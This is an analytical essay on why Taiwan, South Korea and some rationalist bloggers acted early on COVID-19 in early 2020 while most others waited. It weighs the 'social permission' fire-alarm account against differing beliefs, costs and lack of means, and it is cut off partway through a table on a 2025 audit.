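# Who acted early on COVID-19, January to March 2020, and whether the others were waiting for social permission

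## What social permission means, and what was known by which week

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus that was new to medicine. Its first known cluster of cases appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO) first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Public evidence of the danger grew during the ten weeks between the first public notice and that announcement, but most people, firms and governments outside East Asia changed little. Some households did store food, some companies cancelled trips, and a few governments took precautions from January on.

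Many people, especially those who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), say that those who didn't act early on COVID-19 were waiting for social permission. Social permission is the sense that one can act on a danger without looking foolish, alarmist or disloyal, because others visibly accept that it is real. This explanation may be partly right, but people also wait because they think the danger is unlikely, because the precaution doesn't seem worth the burden, or because they lack the means or the legal power to act. An observer who sees only the delay can't tell which of these reasons was behind it.

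By mid-February 2020, WHO had confirmed that the virus passed from person to person, China had closed off Wuhan, and WHO had declared its highest formal alert. On 4 February, when there were 176 known cases outside China, WHO's director-general told governments that they had a "window of opportunity", according to the agency's log of its response (WHO, 2020). On 15 February he complained about the lack of urgency in funding. All of this was public, but stocking up on rice and tinned food still felt odd enough that Jacob Falkovich, who writes the blog Putanumonit, claimed at the end of the month that most people needed social approval before they would prepare.

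### The fire alarm and the smoke-filled room

The popular form of the permission account comes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave a building without losing face. Most alarms go off without a fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But everyone in the building hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it too. This creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A "fire alarm" in this sense is any signal that makes it common knowledge that reacting is acceptable, however much or little evidence it adds. Yudkowsky was writing about advanced AI, and he expected that no such signal would ever come for it.

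His main evidence was an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, they gave students a questionnaire in a small room, let in white smoke through a wall vent, and watched through a one-way mirror. According to the essay *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of students who sat alone left to report the smoke. When three unsuspecting students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the sessions. When one student sat with two people who were working with the experimenters and ignored the smoke, 10% reported it. These samples are small. According to the passage in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*, the 38% comes from eight groups and the 10% is one student out of ten.

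The samples are small, but the effect is hard to explain by chance. If each of three students had the lone student's 75% chance of reporting, independently of the others, at least one would have reported in about 98% of the groups. The actual figure was 38%, which corresponds to a chance of about 15% for each student.

The experiment does not show why reporting fell. Yudkowsky's reading is that the students suspected a fire but were afraid of looking scared. In a long reply to him, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) points out that Latané and Darley leaned towards a different explanation, that a person may fail to see the smoke as a danger when the people nearby look relaxed. Students who stayed reportedly said afterwards that they had thought it probably wasn't smoke. The difference matters a good deal for the pandemic. A man who concludes from his calm neighbours that the virus is no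 threat has a mistaken belief, while a man who thinks it is a threat but hides his bags of rice lacks permission. Neither is seen stocking up, but a good article about the virus might move the first to act and would do little for the second.

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people in a group privately worry but each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. This contains a bit of both readings, because the worry is real but the false inference suppresses it. *Bystander Apathy* distinguishes it from diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes someone else will go first and bear the consequences. Diffusion can hardly explain why people didn't stock up at home, because nobody else was going to do it for them. It could well explain why an official with bad news left the announcement to a colleague.

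Pluralistic ignorance is fairly common. Geiger and colleagues (2025) asked people in 11 countries about climate change and found that they underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by amounts ranging from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. Telling people the true figures had little effect beyond slightly increasing their willingness to express themselves. The result may not carry over to a virus, which moves faster than climate change, but it is a reason not to assume that people act as soon as they learn that others share their worry.

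Grace also objects that fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky's argument requires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another demonstration, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace tentatively accepts that fear of looking fearful makes people less cautious, but she doubts that groups stay inactive until one big signal frees them to act. In her account, concern builds as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people warn of the danger early despite the embarrassment.

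The two pictures are hard to tell apart by the shape of the response to an epidemic. Yudkowsky's implies a sudden jump and Grace's a gradual rise, but the evidence itself was growing exponentially, so people who responded in steady proportion to it would also have seemed to react all at once.

### Thresholds

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a group can fail to act even when most of its members would like to. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* defines a person's action threshold as the number or share of others who must already be acting before that person will act. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

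He asks the reader to imagine 100 people in a square, close to a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the average threshold rises by only 0.01, but nobody joins the first person and the riot ends with one rioter.

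In symbols, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) the share who are acting at step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at the first r where F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, put the condition for a full cascade in a form one can check by counting. For every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. In the altered crowd this fails at L = 1, because only one person qualifies. They also give an extreme case, a group in which every single member has a threshold of 1. Everybody is keen, there is nobody to start, and so nothing happens.

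The reasoning about the broken window also applies to stocking a cupboard or cancelling a conference in February 2020. People may already have been worried while the streets were quiet, so a rush on the shops did not prove that everyone had just changed their mind. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

The warning also applies to the social permission explanation. A threshold combines every advantage and disadvantage that depends on what others do, and embarrassment is only one of these. A company that cancels its trade fair alone may lose customers to rivals, but it loses none if all its rivals cancel too. That company would wait for the others even if its managers felt no embarrassment about going first.

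The missing person may matter less than Granovetter's model suggests, because the people in it follow their thresholds perfectly. Macy and Evtushenko let them make mistakes, so that someone occasionally acts a little before or after reaching the threshold. With an average error rate of about 3%, much of the fragility went away, because sooner or later someone filled the gap by mistake and the rest followed. These mistakes had more effect in larger groups. So the lack of one bold shopper probably didn't hold back a country of tens of millions for weeks. Either thresholds were high nearly everywhere, or people couldn't respond to others' preparations because they couldn't see them, as with rice stored at home.

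The model does give some reason to think that a visible individual could matter. If the altered crowd gains one outsider who riots regardless of what others do, two people are now rioting. The two people with threshold 2 then join them, which makes four, and the cascade continues until everyone has joined.

### When a precaution pays

Whether waiting was a mistake depends on what the precaution costs. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is higher than the break-even probability, which is the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would avert. Suppose a store of food costs $100 and would save its owner $2,000 in a bad epidemic by preventing missed work, purchases at panic prices or an infection caught in a queue. The break-even probability is then 100/2,000, or 5%. The $2,000 is invented, but $100 is roughly what Falkovich estimated for a month of dry food and disinfectant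 wipes.

Even 5% is too high a break-even probability, because food keeps. If the household eventually eats $80 worth of it, the real cost is $20 and the break-even probability is 1%. Somebody who gave a pandemic a one in ten chance in mid-February, which would have been a fairly relaxed view, should still have bought the food.

Closing a city is harder to justify than buying household supplies. Suppose a month of closure costs $10 billion in lost output and would avert $16 billion of harm if an epidemic is coming. The break-even probability of an epidemic is then 62.5%, or about 78% if the closure has only an 80% chance of working. These figures are also made up, and the result depends on the ratio of cost to harm averted. A closure that would avert $200 billion of harm would break even at 5%. But closures tend to cost a large fraction of what they save, and whoever orders one is spending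 other people's money. Unlike a household that bought nothing, a mayor who kept the restaurants open in February may not have been making a mistake.

The same calculation can include embarrassment. If C is the cost, L the loss averted and S what a person would pay to avoid looking foolish, the break-even probability is (C + S)/L. For someone who would pay $300 to avoid being seen stockpiling rice, it rises from 5% to 20%. If nobody sees the rice arrive, S is zero and the break-even probability stays at 5%. S also shrinks as more neighbours stock up, which is one way to get a threshold like Granovetter's.

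### Four reasons to wait

The candidate explanations can now be stated with what one should expect to find if each of them is true.

- People had no permission. They took the danger seriously and held back because of how acting would look. In that case they should have taken hidden precautions earlier than visible ones of similar cost, and private messages and bets should show more worry than public talk. A signal from someone they trusted should have moved them even when it came with no new evidence.
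- People had different beliefs. They sincerely thought a pandemic unlikely, or mild, or somebody else's problem. Hidden and visible precautions should then have waited equally long, and people's private bets should match their public calm. New facts about the virus should have moved them.
- Acting cost too much. Cheap precautions should have come first, whether or not anyone could see them, and those who could act cheaply should have gone before those who couldn't. A software firm whose staff can work from home should beat an airline by weeks.
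- People lacked the means or the authority. They should have said openly that the danger was real, asked for what was missing, and acted within days of getting it.

In practice the tests overlap because hidden precautions are often cheap, so an early hidden purchase could support the cost explanation equally well. The useful comparisons are between precautions that cost about the same but differ in who can see them.

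A signal from a trusted person is even harder to interpret, because people trust someone partly because they think that person knows something. If a doctor starts to wear a mask, her neighbours may feel freer to wear one, or they may infer that she has heard something at the hospital. Separating these explanations requires a signaller who plainly had no inside knowledge, or an audience that already had all the facts. More than one explanation can also apply to the same person. A health officer may believe in the danger, fear the headlines and have no working test, all in the same week.

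### The record from 31 December to 23 March

Most of the dates below come from WHO's log, which omits the closure of Wuhan. The closure took effect on 23 January, but *Timeline COVID-19*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, lists it under the 24th, next to a WHO decision that WHO dates to the 23rd. For Italy, Medical Xpress' *10 Italian towns in lockdown over coronavirus fears* (2020) covers the first local closures, a University of Milano-Bicocca summary the decree that followed two days later, and the Law Library of Congress (2020) the measures of March. Sources differ on the date of the American warning. The transcript from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2020) is headed 26 February, but the newspaper reports in KFF Health News' *Not a question of if but when* date the briefing to the 25th.

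| Date (2019–20) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission reports a cluster of pneumonia cases; WHO's office in China picks up the notice |
| 14 January | WHO relays a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" of spread between people, and says that limited spread is possible |
| 21–22 January | WHO's regional office, then its mission to Wuhan, report evidence of human-to-human spread |
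| 23 January | China closes Wuhan |
| 30 January | WHO declares a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC), its highest formal alert; 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 21–23 February | Italy closes public places in ten northern towns, then creates a "red zone" of 11 municipalities |
| 25 February | The CDC warns Americans to expect spread in their communities |
| 8–9 March | Italy restricts much of the north, then the whole country of 60 million |
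| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 23 March | The British government announces a lockdown, a legal order to stay at home except for listed purposes |

The situation in January was less clear than it looks in hindsight. On the day WHO passed on the "no clear evidence" finding, Chinese health officials were warning of a major public health event on a closed conference call, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. Eleven days earlier, police in Wuhan had reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus. Private alarm alongside public calm is what one would expect if people lacked social permission. But Li was dealing with the police, and fear of punishment is much stronger than fear of looking silly, so it belongs with the risks of acting.

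Experts with the same information also disagreed. WHO's emergency committee, made up of 15 independent specialists, met on 22 January without reaching a conclusion. The next day its members split evenly on whether to recommend the alert. Several were against it because they thought there was still too little information for a decision with no option between yes and no. A week later the committee recommended it. Until the last days of January, then, an ordinary reader who felt unsure shared that doubt with some of the experts.

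Inaction in February is harder to excuse. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Second report on progress* (2021), a review for WHO's executive board, concluded that only a minority of countries had made full use of the information they had. In the Panel's view, the figures of 4 February, over 12,000 confirmed cases in China and 176 elsewhere, were a clear signal to any country with even a handful of cases, and "in far too many countries" governments ignored it. The Panel was writing a year later and acknowledges that shortcomings are easy to identify with hindsight. But hindsight affects its judgment of the figures more than the figures themselves, which were public on the day.

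In February, nobody outside China could know how bad things would get at home. Nancy Messonnier, who gave the CDC's briefing on 25 February, told reporters that community spread in the United States was only a matter of time, but that it might be reasonably mild or very severe. The country then had 14 confirmed cases, not counting people the government had flown home. The count was low partly because doctors were still looking mainly at travellers and their contacts, and only 12 state or local health departments could run the test, so it was little reason for reassurance.

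Messonnier's briefing also shows that permission and evidence can be hard to separate. She said she had told her children over breakfast that the family should prepare for serious disruption, and had phoned the school superintendent that morning to ask about closures. This was about as clear as social permission gets, because a senior official was telling the nation that she had taken the slightly embarrassing step of preparing early. But when a reporter remarked on the change of tone, Messonnier attributed it to the past week's data and the spread in other countries. A parent who bought tinned food that evening could have been responding to her example or to the data.

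The day before, the leaders of a joint WHO and Chinese mission had warned that much of the world was not ready, "in mindset and materially", for the measures China had used. "Mindset" could cover both a lack of social permission and mistaken beliefs, while "materially" refers to a lack of means.

### Six weeks of doubling

Much of the disagreement about February is over how to extrapolate from small numbers. An epidemic's doubling time is the number of days it takes for the number of infections to double. Falkovich put it at about five days for cases outside China. WHO's counts of 98 cases on 30 January and 176 on 4 February imply about six days. If 100 cases double every five days, there will be 100 × 2^(t/5) cases after t days.

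| Weeks elapsed | Cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 264 |
| 2 | 696 |
| 3 | 1,838 |
| 4 | 4,850 |
| 5 | 12,800 |
| 6 | 33,779 |

Halfway through the six weeks, the case count is about 5% of its final total, and half of that total arrives in the last five days. Somebody who checks at week three and finds fewer than 2,000 cases in a large country will reasonably feel that not much has happened yet. Each further week of waiting brings only a little more certainty, while the number of cases grows by a factor of 2.6.

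In early February, a person could reasonably decline to extrapolate. Exponential growth always stops at some point, and earlier outbreaks had levelled off long before they reached most of the world. Someone who accepted the five-day figure could still stay calm because they expected isolation and contact tracing to break the trend, rather than out of fear of acting.

Reported cases, however, ran well behind infections. Medical Xpress counted 17 positive tests in northern Italy on Friday 21 February. The Week's *Coronavirus hits Italy as fears of global pandemic rise* gives a lower figure of three for that Friday and a total of 150 within days. Even from 17, reaching 150 takes a little over three doublings, or about 16 days at the five-day pace. The count rose faster than the virus was spreading because doctors had begun to look for it, and many of the infections they found must already have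 been there while the official count was close to zero. Anyone in Europe or America who planned to act once there were cases nearby was therefore planning, without knowing it, to act about two weeks late.

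## Taiwan's early action and the WHO alert that moved few others

Taiwan's government began to act three weeks before it found its first case. On 31 December 2019, the day Wuhan's health commission reported 27 cases of pneumonia, Taiwanese officials began boarding direct flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever. By 30 January, when WHO declared its highest alert, the government had barred Wuhan residents from entering, stopped the export of surgical masks and linked travel records to patients' health records. Most other governments did less in the month after the alert than Taiwan had already done.

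### From the first flights to the mask ration

*Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) lists the government's measures by date up to 24 February. The first measures were modest. From 5 January, the Taiwan Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) collected reports of passengers from Wuhan who had a fever or a respiratory infection. On 15 January, it placed the new disease in a legal category that requires doctors to report suspected cases within 24 hours and lets the government quarantine people (Lin, Tu and colleagues, 2020, *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight COVID-19, Taiwan*). The day before, WHO had relayed the Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people.

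On 20 January the government opened its Central Epidemic Command Center, which could coordinate the ministries and call in extra staff. The same day, a 55-year-old woman who would become Taiwan's first confirmed case arrived from Wuhan and told airport screeners she had a fever and a cough. They sent her straight to hospital.

The government then tightened travel restrictions quickly as the evidence grew stronger, taking the most expensive steps last. It cancelled the entry permits of 459 tourists from Wuhan on 22 January and barred all the city's residents the next day. It extended the ban to nearly all Chinese nationals on 6 February and suspended most passenger flights to China on 10 February.

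Taiwan's officials planned far ahead on masks. On 22 January, the country's factories could make 2.44 million a day, nearly twice local demand, but the government still banned exports two days later. By early February it had fixed the price, taken over the factories' output and sent soldiers to work on the production lines. From 6 February, anyone with a national health insurance card could buy two masks a week for about 17 US cents each. Other measures were harsh. Officials tracked people in quarantine through their phones and fined one couple the equivalent of $10,000 for breaking quarantine.

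In Stanford's *How Taiwan Used Big Data, Transparency and a Central Command*, Wang counts at least 124 measures in five weeks. The number is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the list includes cleaning standards for school buses as well as travel bans. The search for missed cases is a better sign of how the government worked. On 12 February, when Taiwan had fewer than two dozen known cases, its CDC decided to look again at recent patients with severe flu-like illness who had tested negative for flu. According to Lin and colleagues, it found 113 people to test. One of them tested positive on 15 February and died that evening, and contact tracing found three infected relatives.

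*The Use of Digital Tools to Mitigate the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports seven deaths in Taiwan by 6 September 2020, and *Sources of COVID-19-Related Information in People with Various Levels of Risk Perception* reports 919 confirmed cases and nine deaths by 4 February 2021. Taiwan, which had 23 million people and never had a lockdown, therefore had between seven and nine deaths in 2020, or at most 0.4 per million people. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response put the world's recorded toll at the end of the year at more than 1.7 million, or about 220 per million. Two of Lin's co-authors worked for the Taiwan CDC, so they had an interest in praising its measures, but no plausible undercount would close a gap that large.

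### What SARS had left behind

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), another coronavirus disease, killed 774 people worldwide in 2003. Taiwan had 346 cases and 37 deaths, and the infrared thermometers at its airports in January 2020 dated from that outbreak. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), describes how governments in the worst-hit parts of Asia drew up chains of command for the next outbreak and made new central agencies responsible for health protection. Officials in Taipei therefore only had to decide when to open an epidemic command centre, without having to persuade anyone that it was a sensible thing to have.

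They also had reasons not to rely on what Beijing announced. Taiwan is not a member of WHO, and The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, argues that Taiwan's lack of access to data forced it to be self-reliant. On 31 December, the Taiwan CDC's deputy head, Lo Yi-chun, already thought person-to-person spread was plausible. The agency emailed WHO that day to ask for more information, and two Taiwanese experts went to Wuhan in early January to find out more. These actions don't prove distrust, but they are consistent with not wanting to depend on someone else's announcement.

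Since SARS, many people in Taiwan had worn masks in flu season and on crowded trains. Lin and colleagues report that when news of the epidemic came, people used the masks they had at home or rushed to buy more, even though the Taiwan CDC advised that healthy people needed them only in hospitals and crowded enclosed places. These people acted without waiting for official permission, and hardly needed any from their neighbours because a mask on a Taipei train looked normal. The embarrassment term S in the break-even formula, (C + S)/L, was therefore close to zero.

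Taiwan's early action therefore does not clearly support any single explanation of who acts early. The memory of SARS made officials expect the worst and kept precautions from looking silly, and the equipment and procedures left over from it made the first steps easier. Taiwan does show that the evidence in early January was strong enough for a reasonable government to act on.

### South Korea's meeting at the railway station

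On 27 January, when South Korea had four known cases, its health officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies away from their New Year holiday to a meeting in Seoul's main railway station. According to Dawn's *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), the officials asked for a test immediately and promised to approve it quickly. They approved the first on 4 February and the second on 12 February. A test approved in a week might be unreliable, so the government checked the laboratories' results against its own on an initial set of samples. Seven weeks after the meeting, South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people.

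Acting this quickly requires legal authority as well as nerve. ProPublica's *How South Korea Scaled Coronavirus Testing While the US Fell Dangerously Behind* describes an earlier reform that let Korean officials approve tests almost instantly in an emergency.

A 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) motivated the South Korean officials. It infected 186 people in the country and killed 38, and critics attacked the government of the day as slow and secretive. After that, officials like Lee Sang Won, an infectious disease expert at the Korean disease control agency who was at the station meeting, found it embarrassing to be late. "We can't ever forget the incident," Lee said.

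This makes the embarrassment term, S, negative. For someone who would pay $60 not to be caught unprepared again, S is −60, and the break-even probability for the $100 store of food falls from 5% to 2%. This supports part of the permission account, because it suggests officials care how acting will look. But MERS must also have made Lee and his colleagues think an epidemic more likely. He told Reuters they had believed the virus "could develop into a pandemic", which is a statement about evidence.

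### Islands and luck

Some writers on AI cite Taiwan as proof that governments can respond well to a new danger. An obvious objection is that Taiwan was lucky and, as an island, could watch its borders easily.

Though an island, Taiwan was closely connected to China. It lies 81 miles from the mainland, and Wang and colleagues report that it received 2.71 million visitors from there in 2019, while 850,000 of its citizens lived in China. One forecast predicted that Taiwan would have the second-highest number of imported cases outside China. New Zealand is also an island country and is far more remote, yet the virus spread rapidly there in the first three weeks of March, and the government imposed a strict lockdown on March 25.

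Several governments on the Asian mainland also moved early. The Panel's companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), reports that Thailand had opened its emergency operations centre by 4 January, nine days before it reported its first case. In Viet Nam, which shares a land border with China, the health ministry was working on an urgent action plan from 16 January. Most of the early movers had been through SARS or MERS, and that experience predicts early action better than being an island does.

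Luck deserves more weight in explaining Taiwan's success. Taiwan's first known patient wore a mask on the plane, stayed in her seat and reported her symptoms on arrival. The patient found by retesting in February had been ill without a diagnosis and infected a few relatives, but could have infected many more people. South Korea was less lucky, although its officials had been among the quickest in the world to get a test. In mid-February, cases spiked at a church in Daegu, and when the city tested almost all of the church's 10,000 local members, about 40% were positive. By mid-March, the country had more than 8,000 known infections.

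Geography and luck probably account for a good part of Taiwan's low death toll, but they can't explain why its officials boarded those planes on 31 December, before either had a chance to affect the number of deaths.

### An alert with no middle setting

Taiwan's government could raise its travel warning for Wuhan in three steps, but WHO's emergency committee could only recommend for or against declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). When the committee split over that decision in January, it had reports of 557 confirmed cases in China and 17 deaths. It also had an early estimate that each infected person passed the virus to between 1.4 and 2.5 others; an outbreak grows when that number is above 1. The committee asked for an intermediate level of alert, according to WHO's statement after the meeting (WHO, 2020).

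A week later China had 7,711 confirmed cases, and the committee changed its advice. It judged in WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing in proportion to the risk. It also advised against any restriction on travel or trade. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on outbreaks that WHO's member states agreed in 2005, required governments that significantly held up international traffic to send WHO their reasons within 48 hours. The committee wanted the emergency declaration seen "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China".

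A minister who read all this would have found clear advice to test and trace, some reassurance about China, and a warning against the border measures Taiwan was already taking.

### The lost month

The Panel's main report calls February 2020 "a lost month" in which governments could have curtailed the epidemic. Most waited until cases were widespread at home, they saw the virus spreading elsewhere, or their hospitals were filling up.

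The Panel gives two reasons. Governments did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while they were uncertain how bad the virus would be, "wait and see" looked cheaper and less consequential than acting. Neither reason involves embarrassment. This may partly be because the Panel relied heavily on official submissions, interviews and published studies, and health ministers are unlikely to volunteer that they were afraid of looking foolish. The Panel also studied 28 countries picked partly for their good or bad outcomes, which makes it easy to see the successful countries as prudent and the unsuccessful ones as in denial.

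But the second reason is quite believable without hindsight. Waiting costs nothing on the day, while ordering masks or cancelling events costs money at once. Those who waited wrongly treated February as a chance to learn more at little risk, while infections kept doubling.

### The false alarm of 2009

Governments also had some grounds for discounting a WHO alert. In 2009 WHO declared a PHEIC and then a pandemic over H1N1 swine flu, a new strain of influenza. It was mild for most people, though it may have killed 280,000. Clift (2020), in *Coronavirus*, recalls that critics accused WHO of declaring too soon and overreacting, and suggests that the criticism may have contributed to its delay in declaring an emergency over Ebola in 2014. Some also accused the drug industry of influencing the 2009 decision, which The Nation's *How Prepared Are We for the Next Great Flu Breakout?* dismissed as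 nonsense.

Did the criticism also slow WHO down in 2020? The dates suggest that it did not, or not by much. *Evaluating the WHO’s framing and crisis management strategy during the early stage (2020)* compares the two outbreaks:

| | Swine flu, 2009 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Days from the first case abroad to the PHEIC | 11 | 17 |
| Days from the PHEIC to the word "pandemic" | 47 | 41 |
| Cases outside the country of origin two days before "pandemic" | 26,563 | 28,673 |

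The first two rows add up to 58 days in both cases. One could reply that COVID-19 was much more severe and called for a faster decision, so matching the pace of 2009 was too cautious.

The effect on governments may have been larger, although the evidence for it is indirect. WHO had declared five PHEICs before COVID-19, over swine flu, polio, Zika and two outbreaks of Ebola, and none of these emergencies had forced a rich country to close its cities. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of the chance that the sixth would. If an event has happened in s of n trials, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For zero in five, that is 1/7, or about 14%.

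An official who knew nothing about the virus except WHO's track record, which included false alarms, could thus reasonably have refused to close a city in February if the break-even probability was 62.5%. The same official should still have made cheap preparations, such as buying tests and masks, for which a break-even probability of a few per cent is more likely.

### Why the alarm did not work

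A year after the pandemic announcement, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said it was still not clear why some countries had acted on the warnings and others were slower, according to Medical Xpress (2021). One possible answer is that the PHEIC declared on 30 January never became common knowledge. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense has to be a signal that everyone recognises, but Clift describes public recognition of the term PHEIC as extremely low. People who did know what it meant had no reason to think that those around them knew too.

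The word "pandemic" is familiar, but it has no standing in the International Health Regulations, and WHO's use of it on 11 March gave no government new powers. Yet at least 16 countries announced lockdowns of some kind in the following week, by Clift's count. WHO's emergencies director, Michael Ryan, complained in Medical Xpress (2022) that the world was "possessed with the word pandemic" and that the January warning had been far more important.

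This seems to strongly support the common knowledge reading, but much else had changed by March. Known cases outside China had risen from about 100 to more than 28,000, and Italy had locked down two days before the announcement. Clift finds it hard to believe that the word had no effect, but accepts that nobody can show how large the effect was.

Waiting for social permission is a weaker explanation for governments. Health ministries had every reason to know what a PHEIC was, and each knew that the others had received the same notice. WHO had also told them to find cases, isolate them and trace contacts. An official who ordered laboratory supplies or trained contact tracers in early February would have had WHO's backing, and few voters would have noticed. If officials had been convinced of the danger and only lacked political cover, this work should have expanded quickly after 30 January,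 but in most countries it didn't. They may have needed cover from their own prime minister or finance ministry rather than from WHO, but the simpler explanation is that most of them did not yet expect a disaster at home.

Another possibility is that governments heard the alarm but had no plan they could start. The record of the SARS and MERS countries supports this, as does the Panel's finding that countries with experience of Ebola used it to set up coordination and find extra staff quickly. Only two-thirds of countries reported having full legislation and funding for health emergencies. But official preparedness scores did not predict how well countries did against COVID-19, so having a written plan was evidently not enough. The countries that acted early had developed their plans in response to a recent outbreak, and the people who wrote them still remembered why they were needed.

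A lack of means can't fully explain the inaction either. A government that believed in the danger and was short of equipment should have been asking for it loudly. In February WHO did much of the asking, and its director-general warned early in the month that masks and protective suits could take four to six months to arrive. Governments that waited until March did lack the means by then, partly because of their own delay.

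The United States scored highest overall on the Global Health Security Index, a preparedness ranking. Its health department responded to WHO's alert by declaring its own public health emergency on 31 January. Under American rules, that declaration made it harder for hospitals and universities to use tests they had developed.

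## Bloggers and forum users who prepared in February

Private citizens are a better test of the permission account than governments, because a household could store rice in February 2020 without an emergency law, a laboratory or a finance ministry's approval. Writers on AI most often cite the rationalists, an online community devoted to reasoning well about probability and bias. Yudkowsky and Falkovich both belong to it. Some members regard the community's response to COVID-19 as proof that its methods work.

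### "Seeing the Smoke"

Falkovich published his essay on social approval, "Seeing the Smoke", on 27 February. He began with the harm the virus could do, from closed borders to the death of an elderly relative, and joked that the worst thing would be for others to see you preparing before you had permission. He then gave readers permission to buy food, soap and medicine, and to decide in advance what would make them stay at home. He told them to do this before reading on, because he would offer no more facts, and anyone who had been watching other people for a cue needed to know only that he had staked his own reputation.

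On 17 February, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. Most people who answered thought prices should be falling, but decided to trust the markets over their own judgment. Falkovich, who hadn't actively traded a share in ten years, sold 10% of his stocks and started buying respirators and beans. By 27 February he had a month's supply of necessities at home and had put off booking flights for April. He wrote on Putanumonit that he had no expertise or special information, and differed from others only in caring a bit less about looking foolish and trusting his own judgment a bit more.

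A signal from someone who plainly has no inside knowledge is close to a clean test of whether people were waiting for permission. But Falkovich broke his promise to leave out facts. Further down, he gave the doubling time and put the death rate at 20 times that of seasonal flu. He also blamed two failings. The first was poor arithmetic, which he illustrated with a puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day and cover a lake on day 48. Many people say the pads covered half the lake on day 24, but the answer is day 47. Someone who makes that mistake about a virus needs a correction rather than permission. The second was the wish not to look weird, which he thought strong enough to make journalists miss the story of the decade and traders miss billions in profit. This is more plausible for journalists, who publish under their own names, than for traders, who can sell privately.

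Readers' comments under the essay contain all the main reasons for waiting. One reader thought it was obviously correct to prepare, but extremely likely that those who did would look foolish in six months. Another doubted that the exponential growth would last, because Ebola's hadn't. A third had nowhere to store a month of food and didn't want to give up the gym. An Australian reader wrote some weeks later that they hadn't worried at first because the markets seemed calm. They said the essay changed that, and they filled the pantry and took a child out of school. This sounds more like a new belief than social permission, although the person involved may find it hard to tell the two apart. The British government adviser Dominic Cummings, the essay's most powerful known reader, also said it prompted him to act.

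### A forecast in January

Others in Falkovich's circle had warned about the virus a month earlier. On 26 January, three days after China locked down Wuhan, a user wrote a post on the main forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The user put the probability of a global disaster, defined as over 50 million deaths within a year, at more than 2% and urged readers to prepare.

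The forecast gave a 2% chance of 50 million deaths, nearly 30 times the recorded toll of about 1.8 million at the end of 2020. Something with a 2% chance should fail to happen 49 times out of 50, so the lower toll doesn't make it a bad forecast, and a single outcome can hardly show whether 2% was the right number. The forecast was still useful, because that 2% chance alone meant an expected toll of one million, before adding anything for milder pandemics. The author also expected a vaccine in about a year, which was roughly right.

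Users who replied disagreed about how many people the virus would kill. One offered an even bet that confirmed deaths would not pass 10,000 by the end of the year, but by early February thought it 60% likely that they would. Another estimated that a randomly chosen person had a 1 in 67 chance of dying from the virus, which implies more than 100 million deaths. A third staked £500 against £50 that this estimate was at least ten times too high, and he was right, going by the recorded death toll. If people had been hiding their fears for lack of social permission, their bets should have been more pessimistic than their comments. On this page, those who proposed bets bet on a milder outcome.

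One user found the bets morbid, worried about how they looked to outsiders, and suggested deleting them. Others defended them as a way to keep people honest. So the embarrassment term S was slightly above zero even among people who treat betting as a virtue.

Nearly two years later, the person who wrote the January warning recalled staying silent for a while because hardly anyone on respectable forums was predicting anything big. Two friends argued that this silence had nothing to do with the evidence. One of the first people in the movement to raise the alarm had therefore also waited for others, and had an action threshold, in Granovetter's sense, of about two.

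### The audit of December 2025

In December 2025, a critic went through the posts on the rationalists' main forum in date order, compared them with what newspapers, officials and the public were doing, and concluded that the community's early warning was a myth. The table lists the critic's main evidence, with one date corrected, alongside what members of the two communities were doing.

| Date (2020) | Rationalists and effective altruists | Others in North America |
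|---|---|---|
| 24–28 January | The forum warning of a possible 50 million deaths | Masks sell out in some shops; 37% of Americans in one poll are very concerned about spread at home |
| 2 February | Some have begun to store supplies and cancel large gatherings | *The New York Times* reports that a pandemic is likely |
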